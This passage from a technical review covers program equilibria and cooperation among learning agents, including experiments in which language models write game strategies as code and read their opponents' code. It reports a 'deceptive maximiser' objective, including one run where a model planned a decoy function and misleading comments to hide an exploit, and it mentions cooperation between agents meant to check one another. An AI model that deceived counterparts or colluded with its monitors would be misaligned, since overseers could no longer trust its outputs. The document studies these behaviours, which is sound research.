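Lin and colleagues give two reasons for using code. The first is length, since a policy that takes a few dozen lines of Python may need millions of weights as a neural network. Programs of any length can also take each other's text as input, which large networks can't do with each other's full weights. The second reason is that language models have already learned from existing software what loops, conditions and function calls do, and can recognise the same rule in two different wordings.

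Only the submitted program is transparent. The language model that wrote it acts as the principal by choosing which program to submit, and nobody reads its weights. Cooperation between two such programs is therefore weak evidence about what two large models could learn by inspecting each other.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the following procedure:

1. Each model receives the rules, an objective, the record of earlier matches and the program its opponent submitted last time.
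2. It describes a strategy in English and then writes it as a Python function.
3. The two functions play a match. Each receives the moves so far, its own text and the opponent's current text.
4. Both models see the result and write new programs.

In this loop, the model reads the opponent's previous program before writing its own, and the new program can read the opponent's current one during play. Only reading during play lets a program's action depend on the program it is facing, as in Tennenholtz's program games.

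### How well the models understand the code

In the 239-program test described earlier, models predict whether each program will cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the twelve models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and the others were prompted to think step by step.

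| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |

Mistral Small got 40.2 per cent of the original programs right when it answered at once and 79.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much better programmers, so the figures probably understate what a model can do now.

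The models did worse on programs that use random numbers, but part of that gap may come from the test, which gets the correct answer by running the program. A program that defects with a probability of 5 per cent in each round will cooperate for all ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time, so even a reader who understood it perfectly would often be marked wrong.

### Three objectives

In the main experiment, Kimi K2 wrote all the programs, under one of three objectives. A payoff maximiser is told only to maximise its score. A cooperative maximiser is told to also cooperate where it can, avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, and defend itself if exploited. A deceptive maximiser may mislead its opponent whenever that helps, and is told that the opponent will see its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner paired these types in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, with ten runs of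 ten matches each and ten rounds per match.

All three types earned the most against cooperative maximisers, which lost a moderate amount to the other two. GPT-4o classified each new program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. Deceptive maximisers attempted exploitation most often and were the only type to use feints with any frequency, but permission to deceive brought them little benefit, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Cooperative maximisers mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic.

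In one Coin Game run, the model wrote a deceptive program that did not fully match its plan. In the ninth match, it noticed that its opponent chose coins by a simple fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and pick the best reply, and would hide this with a decoy function and comments describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contains the prediction but neither the decoy nor the comments. The program also seems to mix up the two coins when it predicts where the opponent will go. It does not read the opponent's current code, because the model had copied the opponent's rule from the previous match.

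### History takes over from reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing that code through the program's variables, function calls and conditions. In both games, programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, when neither model had any history to work from, and their use of it then fell sharply.

The models kept responding to each other. From the second match on, the judge found only 9.9 per cent of responses to be independent of the opponent's previous program. But the models now adapted by rewriting their programs between matches, and the programs mostly relied on the moves already played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, as the models dropped the code that analysed opponents and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

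Repetition may therefore explain the cooperation in these games, since tit-for-tat would work just as well if the code were secret. Every pairing had access to code, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of reading code. Programs can adapt without reading one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, three more recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies that respond to the full history of a game.

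A smaller experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner comes closer to testing the effect of reading, but has the same problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare their own text with their opponent's and cooperate if the two are similar enough. Each pair of programs came from separate prompts with no coordination, so a strategy of cooperating only with identical programs would usually fail. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the prompt also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on something like tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that skipped the comparison and played tit-for-tat would have cooperated every time.

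### Which objective would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then treated the three objectives as types in a population and asked which would become more common. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a type's share changes at this rate:

share × (the type's average payoff − the average payoff of the whole population)

Types that earn more than average become more common, and the others become rarer. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive maximisers were both stable, so the starting mix determines which type takes over.

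The paper calls these end states approximate program equilibria, which is generous because a program equilibrium has to withstand every program that a principal could submit, while these populations only had to withstand two other prompts given to the same model. The results do suggest that a cooperative instruction doesn't necessarily fail in a repeated game. All the experiments together cost less than 50 dollars in model usage.

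### Best responses written as code

Lin and colleagues developed a more systematic version of the loop, called Programmatic Iterated Best Response, in December 2025. Two agents take turns. On each turn, one agent's program stays fixed while OpenAI's o4-mini writes the other's program in response. The model then gets feedback from unit tests, which run the new program and return any errors, and from trial games, which return the full record of moves and rewards. An optimiser turns this feedback into written suggestions for improving the prompt, and the model tries again with its weights unchanged. After a set number of turns, the method returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

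The model reads the opponent's program while writing its own, but the program it writes doesn't take the opponent's code as input, so that program can't make its cooperation depend on the opponent's code. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to such a program is always to defect, so this loop would probably end in mutual defection.

The players' interests never conflict in the four tasks Lin and colleagues tested, so none of the tasks is a dilemma. Three are games with three actions per player in which both players always receive the same payoff. The fourth is level-based foraging, where two agents move around a grid collecting food. The original version mixes competition with cooperation, but in Lin and colleagues' version both agents are needed to collect any item, so neither can gain by getting there first.

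The agents reached the best outcome almost at once in all three small games. The Climbing Game suggests that they did not get there by playing best responses. Each cell of the game's payoff table gives the payoff that both players receive.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First player: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First player: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

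Suppose the first player starts with C. The second player's best reply is B, for a payoff of 6. The first player's best reply to B is also B, for a payoff of 7. Neither player then switches, because either one would get less by switching alone. In the experiment, however, the total payoff went straight to 22, or 11 each. Most likely o4-mini picked the largest number in the table, which it could have done without reading the opponent's program.

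Foraging was harder: some games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied widely from one update to the next and fell later in training. The method returned the programs from the 16th update because they had scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring pair of programs is harmless when the agents share a goal, but in a dilemma it would favour cooperative pairs even if one agent could gain by defecting.

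*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a related method in which a language model also writes best responses. These are readable programs instead of the neural networks that earlier methods trained, and the paper reports that the programs perform competitively with the baselines.

### Reading an opponent in order to beat it

Two other experiments used purely competitive games, so they can show whether reading code helps a model at all. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had models rewrite their programs over 15-round tournaments. In one variant, played in Core War, each model could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Core War is a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer's memory.

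| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the version with hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 looked at its opponents' code least often and gained the most. When all the players have access, one model's extra wins are another's losses, so the average change has to be close to zero however useful the code is. These figures can therefore only show which model benefited more than its rivals, and that benefit clearly didn't come from looking more often.

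*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave only one side access to the other's program. Five models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents across four games, using the rules alone, a reconstruction of the opponent's program, or its real source code. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. The models that did worst with the rules alone gained the most from the added information.

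Each model reconstructed the hidden program by watching it play, and could write test opponents to see how it responded. The twelve models that Rahmani and colleagues tested on reconstruction closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starter program's behaviour and the target's. A model may therefore be able to work out much of how an opponent behaves without seeing its code, as long as the opponent stays the same. The targets in these tests did not change, react to being tested or disguise their behaviour.

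### Cooperation without a history

In Glass's plain-English game, one player decides once whether to share or take, and a language model acts as referee. This removes the repetition that complicates the results with Python programs. The strategies are fixed, so the game tests which ones do well rather than what a model would learn to write.

Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. Mirror, which shares exactly when the other player would share with it, scored highest with 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43. A strategy that also punishes anyone who shares with takers came second with 59.01. It took from five more opponents than Mirror did, gaining about 0.68 each time. Four of them kept sharing with it, but the fifth retaliated, which lost it 3.43.

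When Mirror meets Mirror, the rules allow either both players to share or both to take. FairBot avoids this circularity through Löb's theorem, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids it through its small chance of cooperating blindly. In Glass's game, the referee decides, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the choice isn't specific to one model. It still depends on the referee, though, and a different kind of interpreter could read the same two texts and have both players take.

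Glass also simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with three conditional strategies that all share with each other, while unconditional sharers died out. In the rest, a strategy that protects unconditional sharers survived along with them. All the surviving strategies share in both outcomes, but the outcome depends on the starting proportions of strategies that protect unconditional sharers and strategies that don't.

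### Programs that receive a belief

Players usually know something about an opponent's program, but not its full text. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial knowledge by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives against each opponent. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, this is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

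To act on its belief, a program works out what it would do against each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose a program assigns a probability of 70 per cent to facing a conditional cooperator and 30 per cent to facing an unconditional defector. It cooperates if its caution is 0.5 and defects if it is 0.8. FairBot loses its guarantee under this rule because the real opponent may be the defector, even though FairBot can still prove that the programs it counted would cooperate.

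The experiments used eight hand-written programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and receive 2 each, and in the second, both always defect and receive 0. The third is a single mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 and receive 1.5 on average. FairBot is the only program needed in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it at least one time in nine.

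Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency in steps of 0.01. The abrupt jump to cooperation described earlier for a caution of 0.8 also appeared at other levels of caution. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate, and programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. Once a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, every simulated population reached it. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. This kind of cooperation is unwanted where agents are meant to check one another.

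These populations did better than those of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, where deceptive maximisers could also take over the prisoner's dilemma. Both studies used the same method, and their results differ partly because the researchers included different strategies. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs to their library, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. They expect transparency to have a similar effect on frontier language models, but no language model played in their experiments.

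### DupocBot against CupodBot

The same paper settles a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open: what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it can search for. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the same program with cooperation and defection swapped. Earlier proofs had covered only what each does against a copy of itself.

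The answer is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program that sounds friendlier gets nothing. The proof has two steps:

- The formal system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. The two programs' searches must therefore succeed or fail together, which means that they always take opposite actions against each other.
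- DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves only true statements. It can't cooperate with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither fact has a proof short enough for the other program to find. Each program therefore takes its default action.

The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument, along with the other results. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. The result holds for the particular formal system that Duclaux and colleagues define, which includes an axiom that treats the two actions symmetrically.

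The outcome of some pairings remains undecided even with the complete code of both programs. One program in the library defects only against opponents that would cooperate with an unconditional defector. DupocBot wouldn't, so this program cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, which requires proving that one of DupocBot's own searches would fail. Whether such a proof fits within the same length limit depends on an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that it doesn't, so DupocBot defects. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation with full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold with partial transparency.

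## Testing what a cooperative result rests on

The five tests below help to determine whether two trained agents cooperate because each has access to the other's parameters or for some other reason. The agents should play a single round if possible, because reciprocity in a repeated game can produce most of the same results as this access.

It also helps to define cooperation before running an experiment. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count a pair of agents as playing tit-for-tat if the pair earns more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and both agents cooperate less than 65 per cent of the time after the opponent defects. They admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so they also report the probabilities themselves.

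### 1. Cut or scramble the access

Researchers can test what cooperation depends on by freezing both agents and changing what each one sees of its partner. The simplest change is a blank input, but an agent may defect because it never saw one in training. It is safer to show the agent the real parameters of a different partner, drawn from a set that includes defectors. If cooperation depends on transparency, the agent will respond to the parameters it sees rather than to its actual partner, so it will cooperate with a defector when shown a cooperator's parameters. If it cooperates whatever it sees, the cooperation comes from something else, such as training against a copy.

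The next test is to retrain the agents from scratch without access to each other's parameters. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a constant signal leaves only the equilibria of the original game. Agents that still cooperate in a one-shot dilemma after this retraining either haven't reached an equilibrium or have some other incentive to cooperate, such as shared parameters. It also matters if the retrained agents cooperate more than before, since the agents of Weis and colleagues stopped cooperating when they were told whom they faced.

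A test of whether cooperation depends on access to the opponent's parameters has to remove all of that access. Todorov and colleagues set the coupling to zero as a control, and their players defected. In the neural version, however, they removed only the direct term for the opponent's parameter, which the players still received through the small network. The network's weights were too small for this to matter, but larger weights could have restored the access.

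A signal can also contain hidden information about past play. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a repeated dilemma in which each player sees one bit showing whether the two have acted alike in every round so far. Both players can cooperate until the bit changes and defect from then on. This is ordinary punishment for past defection, although it looks like cooperation based on similarity. Computing the signal from the policies before play begins rules this out.

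If agents use each other's parameters only in training, the test is to retrain them with less access to those parameters. Zhao and colleagues replaced the opponent's parameters with a model fitted to its moves, and POLA agents cooperated almost as much. Direct access was therefore unnecessary, but fitting the model took a lot of data. In the long-memory dilemma, each agent observed 400,000 games between sets of updates.

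### 2. Swap the partner

Pair each frozen agent with partners it has never met.

| New partner | Fits transparency | Points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | The agent defects from the first move | It cooperates, so it may cooperate with anyone |
| Unconditional cooperator | The agent treats it differently from the defector | It treats both alike |
| Fresh naive learner | The agent cooperates more as the learner's policy becomes more cooperative | The learner ends up below the mutual-defection payoff, so the agent is exploiting it |
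| Independently trained agent | The two cooperate at once | They defect, so the original pair may have had a private convention |

An agent whose cooperation depends on reading its partner may still defect against an unconditional cooperator, as PrudentBot does by design. In a repeated game, the opening move is the most informative because it can't depend on history. Tit-for-tat cooperates on that move and so loses the round to a defector, but an agent that can read its partner can avoid this loss.

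The POLA and LOQA papers contain the clearest evaluations of this kind for shaping methods. Zhao and colleagues tested agents from ten training runs against a fixed rule that always defects, which in the Coin Game means taking the shortest path to every coin. POLA agents came close to the best possible score against this rule, which is 0. Full cooperation earns each agent a third of a point per move.

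Aghajohari and colleagues ran a Coin Game league with ten trained agents each from LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, plus an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. LOQA agents cooperated almost fully with themselves and lost slightly more to the defector than POLA agents did, 0.05 per move compared with 0.03.

For larger grids, Aghajohari and colleagues set three pass marks, scaled by grid size. On a three-by-three grid, the strictest mark requires agents to earn at least 0.1 per move with each other and lose no more than 0.1 to the defector. The weakest allows a loss of 0.6, about twice what an unconditional cooperator lost in the Best Response Shaping experiments, so an agent that never retaliates could pass.

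Neither evaluation included a fresh naive learner or an opponent trained to exploit the finished agents, and the POLA evaluation also lacked an unconditional cooperator. The finished agents in both papers act only on the history of play, so their scores show that they learned to reciprocate but can't show that they read each other's parameters.

Part of the gap can be filled by calculation, because Zhao and colleagues report the average policies from the small iterated dilemma. POLA's networks often forgave a single defection there, but after mutual defection they cooperated only 2 per cent of the time. Against a persistent defector, such a policy cooperates in about 4 per cent of rounds, and against an unconditional cooperator in about 99 per cent. With the mixed list, the figure against the defector is about 20 per cent. (These are rough estimates, because the average policy may not resemble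 the policy from any one run.)

This test is worth repeating at several points in training. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that once LOQA agents always cooperated, their games contained almost no defections to learn from, and the agents became less likely to retaliate.

### 3. Train a best response

One way to test a cooperative result is to freeze one agent and train a new one against it to maximise only its own payoff, then repeat the test with the roles exchanged. If the new agent's best response is to cooperate when the frozen agent has access to its parameters, but to defect when that access is removed, then the incentive to cooperate depends on the access. If the new agent gets a higher payoff by defecting even with the access intact, the frozen agent's original partner had not found the better policy.

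The test is needed because learning may reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Gradient learning settles where no small step raises a player's payoff, but an equilibrium also requires that no larger change would raise it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that if players take turns making exact best responses and the process converges, they reach at least a local equilibrium. With approximate best responses, they can end up somewhere else. LOLA can also miss an equilibrium because a LOLA agent stops when it can no longer raise its payoff after the opponent's imagined step, even if it could still raise its actual payoff.

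In Todorov and colleagues' model, a local check can make full cooperation look stable even though a player could gain from a larger deviation. At a coupling of 0.7, a player that lowers its parameter from the maximum of 5 to 4.8 loses slightly. It gains if it goes below about 4.67, and with the large deviation described earlier it gains almost a full point. Testing with small random changes, like those in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, could miss such a deviation.

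How the best response plays matters as well as how much it earns. By Hutter's formula, two of his agents that start close to ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other about 65 per cent of the time and earn about 23 each. The best response to either is to always cooperate, which earns about 28.5. So the pair isn't in equilibrium, but the profitable deviation is towards more cooperation.

Finding the best reply to a policy with only five probabilities requires no training. Against POLA's average network policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each defection gains 1 point immediately but loses more than that in lost cooperation, so the best reply is to cooperate throughout. This result doesn't carry over to the Coin Game, where the search program from the Best Response Shaping experiments exploited POLA agents.

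Failing to find a profitable deviation is weaker evidence than finding one. Weis and colleagues trained exploiters against frozen agents in a game where mutual cooperation yields 1 per round. The exploiter trained with A2C averaged about 1.25, and the one trained with PPI about 0.9. Each faced a victim trained by its own method, so either the PPI victim was harder to exploit or the PPI exploiter was worse at exploiting. A better test would train exploiters with several learning methods against the same frozen agent and report the highest payoff.

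### 4. Separate the weights from the behaviour

This test has two parts. In the first, the experimenter reorders and rescales the partner's neurons so that its weights change but its behaviour doesn't. An agent that understands its partner will go on cooperating. In the second, the experimenter changes the partner's behaviour while leaving its weights almost untouched. For example, if the network's final score is 3, a sigmoid turns it into a 95 per cent chance of cooperating, and subtracting 6 from one bias lowers that chance to 5 per cent. This changes a single number in a network with 1,218 weights, and the agent should now defect.

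If the agent defects after the harmless change or cooperates after the harmful one, it is responding to a familiar pattern in the weights, which a defector could copy. Agents that receive a prediction or a similarity signal automatically pass the test with the harmless change, because both depend only on behaviour. To test these agents with a harmful change, the experimenter should change the partner's behaviour in situations that the signal covers poorly.

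When agents have access to the opponent's learning step, the test should compare updates. The first half of the test requires networks that behave the same way to receive the same update. LOLA fails this half because such networks can receive very different updates, while POLA nearly passes. Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they varied only the form of the opponent model. LOLA agents whose own policies were plain lists learned tit-for-tat even when they modelled the opponent as a neural network. They cooperated on 97 per cent of opening moves, far more than LOLA agents whose own policies were networks. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection whatever form the model takes, while the agent's own update relies on more delicate second derivatives.

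### 5. Continue training without shaping

One test continues training the learned policies in two runs, with both agents as naive learners that follow their own payoffs. The agents keep access to each other's parameters in the first run and lose it in the second. If cooperation lasts in the first run but collapses in the second, the access sustains it. If cooperation collapses in both, the shaping term was probably sustaining it.

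If cooperation lasts in both cases, reciprocity is the likely reason. Zhao and colleagues report that naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can settle on tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, though they never find it from nearly random policies. Cooperation may also last because learning has stalled, so it's a good idea to disturb the parameters a little before continuing.

The continuation has to be long, because Hutter's naive learners kept cooperating for a few hundred steps before their cooperation declined. He also set their starting policies by hand, so he didn't test the somewhat different policies that LOLA had learned.

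*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* ran the test on networks trained with LOLA, and the results were erratic. In one run, both payoffs were slightly above the −5 of mutual defection, but the gain vanished as soon as the networks switched to ordinary learning. In another, cooperation fell slightly, but payoffs settled well above −5. Some pairs did slightly better than mutual defection only after the switch. Of the 25 successes in the final 40 runs, 21 came from pairs that had not cooperated steadily through the last 5,000 LOLA steps. Cooperation just before the switch therefore poorly predicts what follows, and the test needs many random starts.

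### How the published results fare

In the table, "passed" means the outcome fits the researchers' explanation that access or shaping produced the cooperation. "By design" means the method guarantees the outcome. None of these experiments included the second half of the fourth test. The easiest missing experiment to run is probably hiding the code in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, where programs used it less as history built up.

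| Result | 1. Access cut | 2. Partner swapped | 3. Best response | 4. Weights and behaviour | 5. Shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA in the iterated dilemma | Passed: naive learners defect | Partly done: other learners only | Failed: M-FOS exploited it | Failed first half | Not tried |
| POLA | Failed: a model fitted to play was enough | Partly passed: defector only | Failed in the Coin Game | Nearly passed first half | Not tried |
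| LOQA | Not tried: training used the opponent's own action values | Partly passed: no naive learner | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Hutter's one-shot dilemma | Not tried | Partly done: other shapers only | Not tried on finished policies | First half by design | Failed, from policies set by hand |
| Todorov and colleagues' fixed coupling | Passed | Not tried | Passed at 1.5, failed at 0.7 | Not tried | No shaping to remove |
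| Networks in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | Proved for a constant signal, not run | Partly passed: separately pretrained networks cooperated | Passed for small changes in 25 of 26 runs | First half by design | Partly passed: cooperation fell but survived in 26 of 28 pretrained runs |
| Weis and colleagues' mixed pool | Reversed: added information ended cooperation | Partly done: fixed strategies | Failed for an intermediate agent, not tried on the final ones | Does not apply | No shaping to remove |
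| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs | Not tried | Partly done: three objectives for one model | Not tried | Not tried in play | No shaping to remove |

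## What training teaches an agent about choices that depend on its own

Tests can show that cooperation depends on access without showing what the agents have learned about the link between their choices. What they learn depends partly on a detail of the training code. One example is the coupled players of Todorov and colleagues in the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At a coupling of 1, their probabilities of cooperating, *p* and *q*, are always equal. If their parameters, *x* and *y*, both start at zero, both players cooperate half the time and get 2.25 each.

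If the first player counts the effect of *x* on *q* as well as on *p*, its gradient is −0.375 + 0.875 = +0.5, and it learns to cooperate more. If it treats *q* as fixed, its gradient is −0.375, and it learns to cooperate less. Wherever the players start, the full gradient, (3 − 2*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*), is positive, and the gradient with *q* fixed, −(1 + *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*), is negative. Two players who use the full gradient therefore move towards full cooperation and a payoff of 3 each, while two who treat each other's action as fixed move towards full defection and a payoff of 1 each. The second pair's payoffs fall as they learn, although each player's step would have raised its own payoff if the other's action had stayed the same.

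A programmer can make this choice without noticing. Todorov and colleagues assign value to parameters by changing each one slightly and measuring the full effect on the payoff, including the effect through the opponent. An ordinary policy-gradient method assigns value to actions instead. It samples actions and makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it. Because the two players draw their actions independently, a player's own draw carries no information about the opponent's, and the average update is −0.375.

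### Influence, reading and likeness

One agent's choice can depend on another's if the second agent influences what the first will learn, if the first reads the second's policy, or if the two policies are similar. Whether each of these links is causal depends on who is choosing.

| Link | Example | For a principal choosing a policy | For an agent choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on later learning | LOLA | Causal | Causal if the opponent learns from that action and they meet again |
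| The opponent reads the policy | Program games | Causal | Usually not causal |
| A signal measures likeness | Threshold policies | Causal, because a new policy changes the signal | Not causal |
| Likeness without a signal | Two copies of one model | Not causal, unless the principal controls both | Not causal |

An agent's influence on its opponent's later learning runs forward in time. If the opponent learns from today's move, cooperating today can lead it to cooperate tomorrow, and cooperating for that reason is consistent with causal decision theory. The extortion that leads shapers to cooperate works in the same way. With exact gradients, however, the opponent's update depends on the agent's parameters and not on the action the agent samples, so a single action may have no effect on what the opponent learns.

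In a program game, the principal's choice of program affects the opponent's response, but the running program's output usually comes too late to do so. The exception is when the opponent reads the program by simulating it, as ε-grounded FairBot does. The running program may then be unable to tell whether it is the real player or the simulated one, and if it is simulated, its output affects the opponent's real move. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises its principal's expected payoff by at least 1.5 × (1 − ε) through the simulated case and lowers it by at most 1 through the real one. A causal reasoner that aims to maximize its principal's payoff should therefore cooperate if ε is below a third.

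Agents can act alike without reading each other's parameters. If two principals rent the same model, their agents will tend to act alike, but if one principal switches to another model, the other's agent doesn't change. A decision about one agent also changes the other only when whoever makes it controls both, as the developer who trains them does, or when a signal of their likeness affects what the agents do.

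### Does the principal's viewpoint avoid the dispute?

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* analyses the choice of the principals who design the agents. This avoids the question of whether an agent should cooperate with its copy, which is the focus of most writing on Newcomb's problem. The principals are in an "ordinary strategic situation", because each submits a policy and the policies determine the payoffs. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same choice to a principal, as long as one principal's choice is not evidence about the other's.

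*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly treats the agent's decision theory as a variable that someone could set. The best setting depends on how much it affects the prediction, which can range from not at all to completely. Suppose the closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing, and the open one holds a thousand. Installing a theory that recommends taking only the closed box is better if doing so raises the chance that the box is full by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the setting has no effect on the prediction, an agent that takes both boxes ends up a thousand dollars ahead. Both answers follow from ordinary causal reasoning about what to install. The paper adds that two theories that recommend the same act might still differ in how easy their followers are to predict.

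This approach has a problem when the principals are alike. In the threshold game with a lone defector's payoff of 5, a principal that faces a threshold of 1 and treats it as fixed should pick 0.75. Suppose both principals ask the same language model which threshold to submit and follow its advice. If it recommends 0.75, they get only 2.69 each, whereas they would get 3 each if it recommended 1. An agent playing its copy faces the same question of whether to treat the other's choice as fixed.

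The approach also assumes that the submitted policy determines what the agent does. This is true of a short program or a frozen network, but it may not be true of an agent that reasons again when it acts. By then the opponent has already read its policy or received the signal, so an agent that reasons causally will defect, and an opponent that can foresee this will not cooperate. The principals can work out which policy to submit, but an agent that deliberates still needs a reason to follow it.

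### When the reward depends on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard reinforcement learning behaves in situations like Newcomb's problem. It models them as Newcomblike decision processes, in which the reward and the next state can depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes.

They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. Once many of these cars are on the road and people know they now always drive carefully, other drivers start cutting them off. Comparing days can't reveal this disadvantage, because drivers are responding to the cars' policy and not to any one day's choice.

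The learners in the paper are value-based, which means that they estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 5. The predictor knows the agent's probability *p* of taking only the closed box, and fills that box with probability *p*. The average rewards are:

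- 10*p* for taking the closed box alone
- 10*p* + 5 for taking both boxes
- 5 + 5*p* for the policy as a whole

The best policy always takes the closed box alone and earns 10. But at every value of *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a value-based learner moves towards taking both and ends up with 5.

A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would earn more than the ones it takes. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the highest-valued action, its policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but it may not be the best policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent that always uses the agent's policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players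 use them. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against such an opponent, the learner can therefore settle only on defection, although a policy of cooperating would earn 3 instead of 1.

The result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. If it stops, the theorem implies only that the actions it still takes all earn the same, which is true of any policy that always takes a single action. An agent might therefore keep taking one box simply because it no longer tests what taking both would earn.

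A learner may also never settle on a policy. In one experiment, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in each city with the same probability that the agent will go there. Avoiding Death is worth 10, meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5, and meeting him in Damascus is worth nothing. The only ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time and averages about 6.7, which is also the best possible average. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners, which choose higher-valued actions more often and become less random over time. These reliably found the policy within 5,000 rounds if their randomness faded slowly enough. A learner that picks the highest-valued action except for increasingly rare random trials can't converge here, because it never mixes the two cities in that ratio.

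A second experiment used rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scored 1 and a loss scored -10, against an opponent that copied the agent's probabilities. In the five runs shown for learners that chose a random move at a small fixed rate, the favoured move kept changing, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that neither these learners nor softmax learners can settle in this game. Their problems have only one state and two or three actions, so the experiments illustrate the theory but do not show how often large networks would fail this way.

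### What the predictor knows

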